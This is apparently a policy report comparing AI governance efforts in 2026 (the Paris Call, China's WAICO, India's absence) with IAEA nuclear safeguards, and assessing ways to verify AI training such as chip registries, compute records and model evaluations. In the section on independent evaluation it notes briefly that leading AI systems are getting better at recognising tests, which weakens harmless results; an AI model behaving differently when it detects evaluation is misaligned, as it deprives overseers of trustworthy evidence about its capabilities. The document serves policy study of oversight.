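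These rules allow a minority of members to make decisions. If all 29 original signatories joined, 20 would make a quorum, and 14 votes would carry a decision. (Magliveras says 13, but that is just short of two-thirds of 20.) With 37 members, 17 votes could be enough. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so at first two governments could make a quorum. Magliveras worries that WAICO would be little more than a bilateral arrangement, at least until others ratified.

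Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into classes and has a special one for the poorest. WAICO can also earn money from joint projects and accept gifts from companies, individuals, other organisations and governments. The Council has to approve these gifts, and they must not distort WAICO's work. A Chinese cloud company could offer to pay for a training course that uses its products, and the Council would have to judge whether that would distort WAICO's work.

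WAICO's tasks are all civilian. It is supposed to match countries that need AI with suppliers, build skills, align national strategies and technical standards, support open-source AI, and coordinate its work with the UN process. Of the five functions of a multilateral AI body, these tasks cover spreading access and setting standards, with some scientific cooperation. WAICO's founding purposes include addressing AI risks collectively, but it has no system for reporting incidents and no power to verify anything. Magliveras thinks it could eventually produce binding principles without a new treaty, but even then nobody at WAICO would have the job of checking whether developers followed them.

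The help offered so far is real but modest. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that, at the launch, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Shared equally among the 36 other signatories, that would be about 28 people per country each year. Training 28 officials would make a noticeable difference to a ministry with no AI specialists, but they would still need computers to work on.

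### India's decision to stay out

India signed neither the Paris Call nor the WAICO agreement. Its absence from WAICO is more surprising. WAICO's stated aims are close to India's own: capacity for developing countries, wider access and respect for the UN. At least seven members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that India helped found, have signed: China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Iran.

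*The geopolitics of AI* (2026), a commentary in the Indian magazine The Week, argues that India risks isolation. India was about to host the BRICS summit while most of the group's best-known members were building an AI organisation without it. If those governments settle their positions in Shanghai first, India may have little chance to influence them in BRICS. The same could happen at the UN, where 37 states with a common text would be a considerable bloc.

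India's reputation may suffer more than its influence within BRICS. BRICS adopts its declarations by consensus, so India can still refuse wording on AI that it dislikes. But India claims to speak for the Global South, and dozens of governments from the region have now joined an organisation with a budget and training places. India's own summit in February produced voluntary charters and no money for other countries.

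The Week suggests that India may have stayed out because of security concerns and its other alignments. Whatever its actual reasons, India has a good case for caution. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly clash on their disputed border in 2020, and India has since banned hundreds of Chinese apps on security grounds. A Shanghai-based body that matches countries with AI suppliers would probably promote the kind of technology India has been trying to keep out of its networks. Pakistan is a founding member and could vote on any Indian proposal. Indian ministers have also argued all year that AI governance belongs at the UN, a position that would be harder to maintain if India joined a rival forum.

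Another possible but weaker reason for caution is that India might fear losing the American-designed chips its public compute programme runs on if it joined a Chinese organisation. But Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement the following month. India has more to lose than Kazakhstan, although the United States also has more reason to keep India close.

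India has joined a Chinese-led institution before. It was a founding member of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing, where it is the second-largest shareholder and one of the largest borrowers. Votes in the bank depend largely on shares, so India's size gives it influence there, whereas in WAICO it would have one vote out of 38.

Waiting also has a drawback, because early members will write the rules of procedure and financial regulations that the Council still has to adopt. India could reduce this disadvantage by asking for observer status, which the Council can grant, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Observers rarely decide much, but an Indian diplomat at the meetings would at least learn what the members were planning.

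### The two groups compared

| | Paris Call | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Six governments at first and nine a day later, with companies and civil society groups | 37 states had signed by the end of July 2026 |
| Leading developers | OpenAI and Anthropic signed; the US government did not | The Chinese government signed; companies cannot be members |
| Legal form | Political declaration | Treaty that takes effect after three ratifications |
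| Functions | Standards for testing; sharing of incident reports | Access; alignment of technical standards |
| How to join | Endorse the text | Apply to the Council |
| Enforcement | None, apart from existing national laws | No power to verify; members owe annual contributions |

WAICO, the more formal group, asks less of developers. It has a treaty, a budget and a headquarters, but its members have not promised to test any models. The Paris signatories have made fairly detailed promises about testing and shutdown, though no institution oversees those promises.

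The groups overlap. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the September Call, and Kenya also belongs to the international network of testing institutes. These governments seem willing to accept training from China while supporting oversight of frontier models. They could also carry proposals between the two groups, for example by asking WAICO to adopt the incident categories that the Paris signatories agree on.

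### Whether small groups become universal

Supporters of starting small expect the rest of the world to join in time, as has sometimes happened. In 1947, 23 states signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), under which they cut import duties for one another. GATT had 128 members by the end of 1994. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, had 166 members by 2024, accounting for about 98% of world trade.

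GATT grew because staying out put a country's exporters at a disadvantage. Members generally had to offer each other their lowest tariffs, so exporters in a country that had not joined could face higher duties than their competitors. The United States, by far the largest market at the time, was a member from the start, which made those lower duties valuable.

China negotiated for 15 years before it entered the World Trade Organization in 2001, and had to accept terms that existing members set. This supports the argument that India should join new bodies early. But a founder with little bargaining power can still get poor terms. India was one of the 23 founders of GATT, and rich countries still kept quotas on its textiles until 2005, under special arrangements outside the normal rules.

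The Council of Europe's AI convention has grown much less. The 46 member states, 11 other countries and the EU negotiated it, according to the Council of Europe. Two years after it opened for signature, only about a third of those 57 states had signed and none had ratified. States that took no part in the negotiations cannot join until the convention enters into force, so India and China could not have signed. Two years is a short time for a treaty, and the convention may still spread. But a government that ratifies it takes on duties and gains no market, technology or information that it could not get without ratifying.

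WAICO is more like GATT in this respect, because it offers its members something. Its quick growth from 29 signatories to 37 is consistent with that, although signing commits a country to little before ratification. Its benefits are mostly useful to countries that lack AI, so it could take in most of the developing world without giving the United States any reason to join.

The Paris signatories plan to publish their test methods and most of their results. That is good for safety, but it gives outsiders little reason to sign, because they can read the published material without joining. Sharing early warnings about dangerous incidents only among signatories would give outsiders a stronger reason to sign, but it would also leave hospitals in non-member states exposed to those dangers.

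## Whether AI development can be inspected as nuclear material is

Neither the Paris Call nor China's WAICO makes anyone responsible for checking what developers do. The IAEA has inspected nuclear material for decades, and people who want an inspection agency for AI usually point to its record. This works because uranium and plutonium are hard to produce and fairly easy to measure. Advanced AI chips are similar in this respect, but trained models, which are computer files, are not.

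### How nuclear safeguards work

States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, open only selected facilities to inspectors.

A government first declares its nuclear material and facilities, including the design of each plant. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Under the current rules, a government must submit a plant's design as soon as it decides to build. Originally, the design was due only 180 days before the first nuclear material was scheduled to arrive. Early notice lets inspectors see a plant before concrete covers the pipes. It also means a government that starts building in secret has already broken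 the rules.

The operator of each plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material, much as a warehouse does for its stock. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If a physical count finds 104.6 kg, the other 0.4 kg may be measurement error or residue in the pipes, or somebody may have taken it. IAEA analysts investigate if the gap is too large to be explained by the error they would expect from the plant's instruments.

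The "significant quantity" determines how large a loss of nuclear material matters. It is the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", in the IAEA definition quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month.

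Even these figures are disputed. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument that they should be about eight times lower, or 1 kg for plutonium.

Nuclear inspectors cannot measure everything every day, so they put seals on containers and point cameras at storage areas. If a seal is intact, nobody has opened the container since the last visit, and inspectors do not need to measure its contents again. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes seals that inspectors can check on the spot, laser curtains that detect anyone entering a store, and equipment that sends its data straight to headquarters. These systems worked more than 99.9% of the time.

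Inspectors compare the operator's records with what they find, measure radiation and take samples for laboratories to analyse. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, because enrichment leaves microscopic particles that a laboratory can identify years later. Analysts in Vienna check the results against satellite images and trade data.

The IAEA does this with fairly few people. According to the agency, about 275 of its roughly 870 safeguards staff were inspectors who regularly went into the field in the early 2020s, though heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher figure. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,150 field checks at over 1,380 facilities and other locations. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, out of a regular budget of €442.1 million. Member states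 froze the total at its 2025 level, although the amount of material under safeguards keeps growing. 10,000 H100 chips, at around $30,000 each, would cost more than the IAEA spends on verification in a year.

Accounting cannot reveal material that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. IAEA members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A government that accepts it must report more, including its nuclear research and manufacture of centrifuge parts, and must let inspectors visit undeclared locations, usually at 24 hours' notice. By mid-2025, 144 states had a protocol in force.

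A protocol lets the IAEA draw much broader conclusions about a country. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force with 137 states, and that for 75 of them it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For nearly all the others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

If a government cannot explain what the inspectors find, the IAEA's director general tells the agency's 35-state Board of Governors. The board can declare the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions. The IAEA itself cannot force its way into a building.

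### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day and the visit never happened. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

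Iran's president then signed a law suspending cooperation. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi (2025) answered that Iran's agreement with the IAEA remained in force whatever its national law said. He was legally right, but inspectors still needed Iran to let them in. In September the two sides agreed procedures for inspections, and in November the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had been back to many of the undamaged facilities. Iran cancelled the deal that month after the board passed a critical resolution. According to the IAEA (2026), Iran still gave access to undamaged sites in the following months. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power station.

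From its prewar accounts, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% on 13 June 2025, and it had verified all but 8 kg of this. At 60%, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA can no longer determine the stockpile's size or location. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether the plant holds nuclear material. In June the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that the IAEA had been unable to reach any conclusion for 2025 about the material at several Iranian facilities.

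Satellites have helped only a little. In early 2026, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying, and Iran refused the IAEA's request to inspect the site.

Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also worried about confidentiality, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Other governments may consider these reasons a pretext, but an AI agency would face the same fear, because a register of the world's largest data centres would help an air force choose targets as well as help inspectors.

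The last step, reporting Iran to the Security Council, was slow. In June 2026 the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) described this report as required by the IAEA's statute, but the board had still not made it. The board did so on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). That was almost 15 months after the finding of non-compliance, long enough for an AI developer to complete four consecutive training runs of 100 days each. Murphy thought the Security Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any resolution.

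*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They knew what to ask about because inspectors had measured Iran's uranium before the war. An AI agency would start without such a baseline.

### The same steps applied to AI

In the usual comparison, AI chips correspond to nuclear material, data centres to nuclear facilities, and training runs to enrichment. A state would declare its large data centres and keep an account of its chips. Inspectors would check that nobody had used them for a training run that broke the rules.

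| Nuclear safeguards | AI counterpart | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | Well: both are hard to make, and chips are easier to count |
| Enrichment plants and reactors | Data centres | Well for the largest sites, badly for small ones |
| Enrichment | Training runs | Badly: a run leaves no physical trace on the chips |
| Significant quantity | Compute or capability threshold | Badly: the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling |
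| Seals and cameras | Monitoring devices and records of computation | Possibly well, but the technology is immature |
| Additional Protocol | Visits to undeclared sites, interviews with staff, access to research | Fairly well, at a high cost to commercial secrecy |
| Board finding and referral | Decision by a council of member states | Well, including the risk of a veto |

Accounting for chips would be simpler than accounting for uranium. Uranium passes through a plant as gas or powder, and some of it sticks to the pipes. Chips can be counted individually and can carry serial numbers, so if a company declares 10,000 and inspectors find 9,990, measurement error cannot explain the gap.

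Finding out what the owner has done with the chips would be harder. A laboratory can distinguish uranium enriched to 60% from the 4.5% fuel in the Bushehr reactor, but a chip that has spent three months training a model for cyberattacks is identical to one that has spent them forecasting the weather. An inspector who arrives afterwards cannot swab a chip to learn how it was used, so the evidence has to come from records made while it was running.

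### Proposed methods and how ready they are

The largest recent survey of the options, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. It describes six layers of verification: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as channels for whistleblowers. The layers should be largely independent, so that a party that defeated one would still have to defeat the others. But researchers have done little work on how to combine them, or on many of the practical questions that determine whether they are feasible.

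#### Chip registries

A registry would record each advanced chip when it leaves the factory and each time it changes hands. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and look for a random sample of the chips its owner had declared. The sample can be small, even for a large data centre. If 5% of the declared chips are missing, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 1% are missing, inspectors need to check about 300 for the same chance.

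Tracking AI chips requires very little new technology, and states could probably start with new chips soon after agreeing to it. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that can indicate which country a chip is operating in, although customers choose whether to install it. The millions of chips already in use are harder to track, because their owners would have to declare them, and anyone holding smuggled chips would have a reason not to.

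#### Power and site monitoring

A cluster of 10,000 H100s, with its cooling and networking, uses roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes. The largest AI data centres use many times more and need their own substations and rows of cooling equipment. Epoch AI already estimates their capacity from satellite images and building permits, so a government with an intelligence service can do the same.

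The method is therefore ready to find very large sites, but not to determine what happens inside them. A data centre answering questions for millions of customers can use as much power as one training a new model. As at Isfahan, a picture from above can show inspectors where to go, but they still need permission to enter.

#### Records of computation

Inspectors could also draw up accounts for computing time. In 100 days, 10,000 chips provide 24 million chip-hours. Suppose the owner declares 15 million for training, 7 million for serving customers and 1 million for repairs and idle time. Inspectors would then ask what the chips did in the remaining 1 million chip-hours. H100s in normal use would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, a seventh of the amount that triggers extra duties under the EU's AI Act.

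Inspectors would also need to check that the declared training run took place as the developer described. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). While a model trains, the chips occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of its current state, and the developer keeps the full training record. Inspectors later choose a few stretches of the run at random, repeat the calculations and see whether the results match the fingerprints. A developer could not invent a record that passed this check without doing almost as much computing as the record claimed.

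This method is the closest counterpart to a seal and the least ready of those described here. Researchers have tried related techniques on small models, but a frontier run uses an enormous number of chips, and repeating a calculation on different hardware can give slightly different answers. Anyone with physical access to a chip may be able to tamper with what it records. Inspectors would also need a secure place to repeat the calculations, because the record contains the developer's most valuable secrets.

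#### Independent evaluation

An evaluation tests what a model can do, which is much closer to what governments worry about than the inputs measured by the other methods. Evaluators already test frontier models before release, so in one sense this method is the most ready to use.

An inspection agency, though, would have to know that the developer had given it the right model. Digital fingerprints help here too, because inspectors can use them to check that the file they tested matches the one on the company's servers. If a model writes a working cyberattack during a test, that shows it can, but a harmless result is weaker evidence because leading systems are getting better at recognising tests.

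#### Access in place of technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concedes that many of the ideal verification tools are not yet feasible, but argues that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. An inspector who can watch the machines, read the logs and question the engineers can do a reasonable job without a tamper-proof chip. Scher and Thiergart work at the institute that later published the draft treaty against superintelligence.

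This is probably right, but it moves the difficulty from engineering to politics. The inspection methods that states could use soonest expose the most secrets, and those that would protect them need more research. A government that wants inspections within a year or two has to accept intrusive ones. If it will only accept discreet ones, it should be paying for the research now.

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, thinks verification is technically close to impossible. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he pointed to the secrecy of advanced projects, the huge number of users, and the ease with which AI spreads and becomes part of other systems. He was responding to calls for a comprehensive ban. His points are very strong against a ban on using AI, since no agency could inspect every laptop. They are weaker against rules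 on large training runs, which few organisations carry out and which need buildings that satellites can see. The secrecy of military projects remains a problem for both kinds of rule.

### How many chips a rule would have to cover

An agency needs to decide how small a cluster it has to inspect, and the EU's AI Act offers a convenient threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, in which case the developer must notify the European Commission and evaluate the model.

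An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that developers get 40% of that speed in practice, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip would perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, and 10,000 chips would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵. That is well over the EU's threshold, which about 2,900 chips could reach in the same time.

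Suppose researchers find a way to train equally capable models with a third of the operations. A developer could then match a model that previously took 10²⁵ FLOP using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would need only about 965 chips for 100 days, and its training run would be below the legal threshold. The table continues the calculation and adds a model on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

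| Training efficiency | Chips for a model at the EU threshold | Chips for a model like GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 2,900 | 272,000 |
| 3 times better | 965 | 91,000 |
| 9 times better | 320 | 30,000 |
| 27 times better | 107 | 10,000 |

If efficiency tripled every year, the bottom row would describe the world in three years. The 10,000-chip cluster from the example could then train a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Better chips would lower the numbers further. The real rate of improvement is uncertain, but any steady rate would eventually have the same effect. This helps explain why the draft treaty against superintelligence would make owners register even very small clusters.

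How much efficiency gains weaken inspections depends on what the agency is for. If its job is to watch the most capable models at any given time, the gains do little harm, because leading developers use them to train better models and still need huge clusters. If its job is to keep a particular ability rare, such as designing a dangerous pathogen, it would have to inspect smaller and smaller clusters each year, and there are many more small clusters than large ones. A site with 965 chips uses little more than a megawatt, which is unremarkable for a commercial data centre.

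Inspections also have to keep up with the speed of training. A training run that takes 100 days on 2,900 chips takes about ten days on 30,000. Monthly inspections, which the IAEA uses for highly enriched uranium, would be frequent enough for the smaller cluster, but the larger one could start and finish a run between two visits. The biggest data centres would need continuous monitoring, so the agency would depend on the computing records that are least ready for use.

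### Where the comparison fails

A model with a trillion parameters can fit into about a terabyte of storage, which a portable drive can hold. The theft of 25 kg of uranium leaves a gap in the store's accounts, but no count will reveal that a thief has copied a model, because the developer still has the original. The copy is also ready to use, on far fewer chips than it took to train. Nuclear safeguards can continue for as long as the material exists, whereas an AI agency would have to act mostly before and during training. After that, a lot would depend on how well the developer guarded the file, so an agency would probably need to inspect security as well. Such inspections would not help with open-weight models, because their files are public.

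Training compute is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Two developers with identical clusters can get very different results, depending on their data and methods. A company can improve a finished model by training it further, giving it tools, or letting it work longer on each problem, which uses compute after the original run. It can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one. Each of these could lift a model past a capability threshold without changing the compute total for its original run. The amount of uranium-235 that a bomb requires is more predictable. Scientists may argue about whether the IAEA's figure of 25 kg is too high, but new research does not cut the requirement by two-thirds.

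The EU has partly allowed for this, since the Commission can revise the threshold and designate a model that falls below it. An international agency could likewise use compute to decide which developers to examine and evaluations to decide what to do about their models. A company that trained a surprisingly capable model on a small cluster might still escape notice until it released the model or an insider reported it.

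Civilian and military users buy the same chips. Nuclear technology is also dual-use, but inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, and most power reactors need uranium far below weapons grade. Inspectors have no comparable measure to tell a civilian training run from a military one. A language model that summarises medical records can summarise intercepted messages with little or no change.

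Armed forces will also want to keep inspectors out of their data centres. If an agreement exempted these sites, a government could move chips from a civilian data centre to a military one and refuse to disclose how it used them. Nuclear safeguards have a smaller version of this problem, because states can use nuclear material to power submarines, which inspectors cannot freely board. In June the EU noted in a statement that the IAEA was still discussing the necessary arrangements with governments that plan to build such submarines. The exempted nuclear material at least goes into a small number of known reactors, whereas a military data centre could train any model its owner chose.

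### The small number of chip suppliers

Supporters of inspection have a good reply to part of this, because advanced chips are harder to make than enriched uranium. About a dozen countries can enrich uranium, but only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the chips, and three companies make almost all of the specialised memory they need. A registry could therefore start at a handful of factories, where chips are easy to count, and track them from there. Enforcing export controls has given governments some practice at this.

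China is the main gap, because it makes some AI chips in its own factories and a registry in Taiwan would not record them. These chips are weaker, but enough of them can still do the work of strong ones. A worldwide registry would need Chinese factories to take part.

Chips that people already own would matter less over time. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a hidden stockpile remains dangerous almost indefinitely. Chips wear out, and newer ones soon outperform them. If the world's computing power doubles in a year, chips made that year account for at least half of the total by year's end. A registry that started with only new chips could cover most of the world's AI compute within two years, but each year that states wait adds another year's production to the unregistered stock.

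The small number of suppliers does not help inspectors once a model exists. A copied model will run on old chips, including smuggled ones, and factory records cannot show who has a copy.

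## Whether the leading AI states would join, and on what terms

Inspectors can use a chip registry or a training log only if the government that controls the site lets them see it. Most of the chips are in the United States and China. The list of signatories that the President of the Republic of Finland published with the Call for control of frontier models on 21 September 2026 did not include the United States, China, India or the United Kingdom.

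The list is an imperfect guide to who refused, because it is unclear whom else the organisers approached. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes leaders recruiting one another by text message. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said Canada's Mark Carney had joined within ten minutes of being asked. The four governments' actions over the following weeks are better evidence of their views than the list.

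### Where the four governments stand

Britain is the closest to the signatories. It has endorsed the Paris declaration and wants a similar agreement from the G20. The government does not seem to have explained why Britain is absent from the September list. It may prefer a process that it leads.

India does not seem to have given a reason either. Its ministers want states to negotiate AI rules at the UN, and the Call's request for an institution is addressed to UN member states, so the two stated positions are compatible. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, met India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, in June and afterwards called India an influential actor "whose views are important to hear". He listed the Middle East, Ukraine and the coming G7 summit as the topics, according to IANS's *Finnish President hails India’s growing global influence in talks with EAM Jaishankar* (2026).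 Neither man's public account of the meeting mentions AI.

China's president, Xi Jinping, already uses language close to the Call's, which says AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he asked for such safeguards at the White House in September. But Xi did not offer to admit inspectors, and China's own organisation, WAICO, has no power to verify anything. China seems comfortable with the principle and with a body it hosts.

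Of the leading AI states, only the United States rejects the idea of a multilateral body. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled its development, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, regards the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On that view, a rule that slowed both countries equally would still hurt the United States unless inspectors could show that China was obeying it.

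### How the nuclear powers came to agree

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Eleven months later its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would inspect everywhere, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

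The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy the bombs first and set up controls afterwards, and it insisted on keeping its veto. Baruch's order would have opened Soviet plants to inspectors while only the Americans had bombs, whereas the Soviet order would have required the Americans to disarm with little assurance about what was happening in Soviet laboratories. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

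By the time President Dwight Eisenhower tried again, in December 1953, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech, he asked for much less. Governments would contribute some nuclear material to an agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. Moscow was unenthusiastic at first, so the United States and seven other governments began drafting a statute without the Soviet Union, which joined the talks later. The IAEA's Statute came into force in July 1957. The agency did not carry out its first inspection until 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway.

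| Step | Years after the first American test | States that had tested a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | 1 | 1 |
| Atoms for Peace, 1953 | 8 | 3 |
| IAEA Statute in force, 1957 | 12 | 3 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 | 5 |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | 52 | 6 |

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States, Britain seven years after, France almost 15 and China 19. By the mid-1960s both superpowers expected many more countries to follow. Washington feared that an ally with its own bomb could drag it into a war, and Moscow was especially worried about West Germany. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts of what became the NPT to the disarmament conference in Geneva.

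The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the nuclear powers generous terms. They kept their arsenals, while nearly every other member accepted inspectors and gave up the right to build a bomb. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate disarmament in good faith, with no deadline. The Additional Protocol, which followed the inspectors' discoveries in Iraq, again placed most of its new duties on countries without nuclear weapons.

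The superpowers therefore agreed once neither could keep the technology from the other and both wanted to keep it from everyone else. AI already meets the first condition, since Chinese companies build advanced models. It is much less clear that the United States and China both want to keep AI from everyone else. Washington promotes AI exports, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI. The two governments are more likely to share a fear that criminals or terrorists will gain particular abilities, such as designing a pathogen. An agreement about those abilities would be a more promising start than one about AI development in general.

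If AI followed the nuclear timetable, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, an agency would open in 2034 and the main treaty would follow in 2045. This is only one precedent, and states have sometimes acted faster. They agreed a convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. But the IAEA's slow growth supports the Call's modest wording. The agency began with broad political support and few inspections, and governments gave it stronger powers when events alarmed them.

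### Why India reads this history differently

India was one of the 12 countries that negotiated the final draft of the IAEA's founding Statute. Its chief nuclear scientist, Homi Bhabha, objected that safeguards would burden countries that needed help but not countries that had their own nuclear material.

The NPT made this division permanent. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had tested in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. To join, India would have had to renounce the bomb and accept inspectors in its civilian plants, while most of China's went uninspected, and it refused to sign.

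India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. Countries that exported nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which gradually closed off most of India's legal nuclear imports. After India tested weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, defended the tests in the *Foreign Affairs* essay "Against Nuclear Apartheid".

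The United States then helped India obtain an exception. Under a deal the two governments began in 2005, India separated its civilian plants from its military ones and offered 14 of its 22 power reactors for inspection. The IAEA's board approved a special safeguards agreement in August 2008, the suppliers lifted their restrictions that September, and the agreement came into force in May 2009. India kept its weapons and still has not signed the NPT. Jaishankar, then the senior official for the Americas in India's foreign ministry, helped negotiate the deal.

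The suppliers decide by consensus, so even small members could delay the exception. Norway, Ireland and the Netherlands were among six members that pressed for stricter conditions, and all three signed the September Call 18 years later. Indian diplomats may remember those demands when Norway asks India to join another inspection system.

India could draw two lessons from this experience. One is that a treaty with a cut-off date penalises countries that develop a technology late. The other is that a country can stay outside, become too important to exclude and then obtain better terms, although India had to wait 34 years between its first test and the suppliers' decision. In AI, the second lesson would be dangerous if many governments acted on it, because each would have a reason to build as much as possible before a treaty fixed the limits.

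Applying this history to AI is an inference. Singh's essay was about nuclear weapons, and Indian ministers do not mention the NPT in the reported parts of their 2026 speeches on AI. Jaishankar's defence of each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem is consistent with the old objection, but he did not connect the two. Narendra Modi chose aviation and shipping as models for common rules, and in both India has the same formal duties as every other member.

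### What an equal bargain would contain

An AI treaty could end up with a cut-off date like the NPT's almost by accident. For example, it might allow training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP only for companies that had completed one before 2027. OpenAI, which used about nine times that much compute to train GPT-6 Astra, could continue such runs, but an Indian startup would never be allowed to start one. An equal treaty would let any company cross the threshold in any year, provided it passed the same tests and accepted the same inspections.

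AI inspections could be fairer than nuclear inspections under the NPT without any state having to make a concession. Nuclear inspectors spend most of their time in countries that have no nuclear weapons, while AI inspectors would mostly go where the compute is. If they divided their visits in proportion to the compute added in each country since 2022, 72% would be in the United States and 10% in China. India would get few visits until it had large training clusters of its own.

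India would probably also want a guarantee of supply. The NPT promises members access to peaceful nuclear technology but largely leaves exporters to decide what that means. An AI treaty could require a supplier to give notice and reasons before cutting off a member that had followed the rules. Foreign customers had no such protection when Anthropic withdrew its two models in June 2026.

The IAEA again offers a precedent. It keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fuel one large reactor, for members that lose their normal supply through no fault of their own. An AI body could similarly hold contracts for computing time, which would work better than a store of chips because the chips would soon be out of date.

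The leading states' duties would also need fixed dates. Non-nuclear states agreed to accept inspections within a set period after joining the NPT, but the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate disarmament still has no deadline. If Indian companies had to register their chips from the first day, American companies would have to open their training records and suppliers would have to honour their guarantees from that day too.

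The main weakness of an equal bargain is that it would offer the superpowers less than they got in 1968. The United States would receive most of the inspections and no special status. If China also joined, the United States would gain reliable information about Chinese developers, which is valuable to a government worried about losing its lead. India might also ask to keep its military data centres outside the system, as it did with its military reactors. Giving every state the same exemption would keep the treaty equal but leave inspectors with much less to see.

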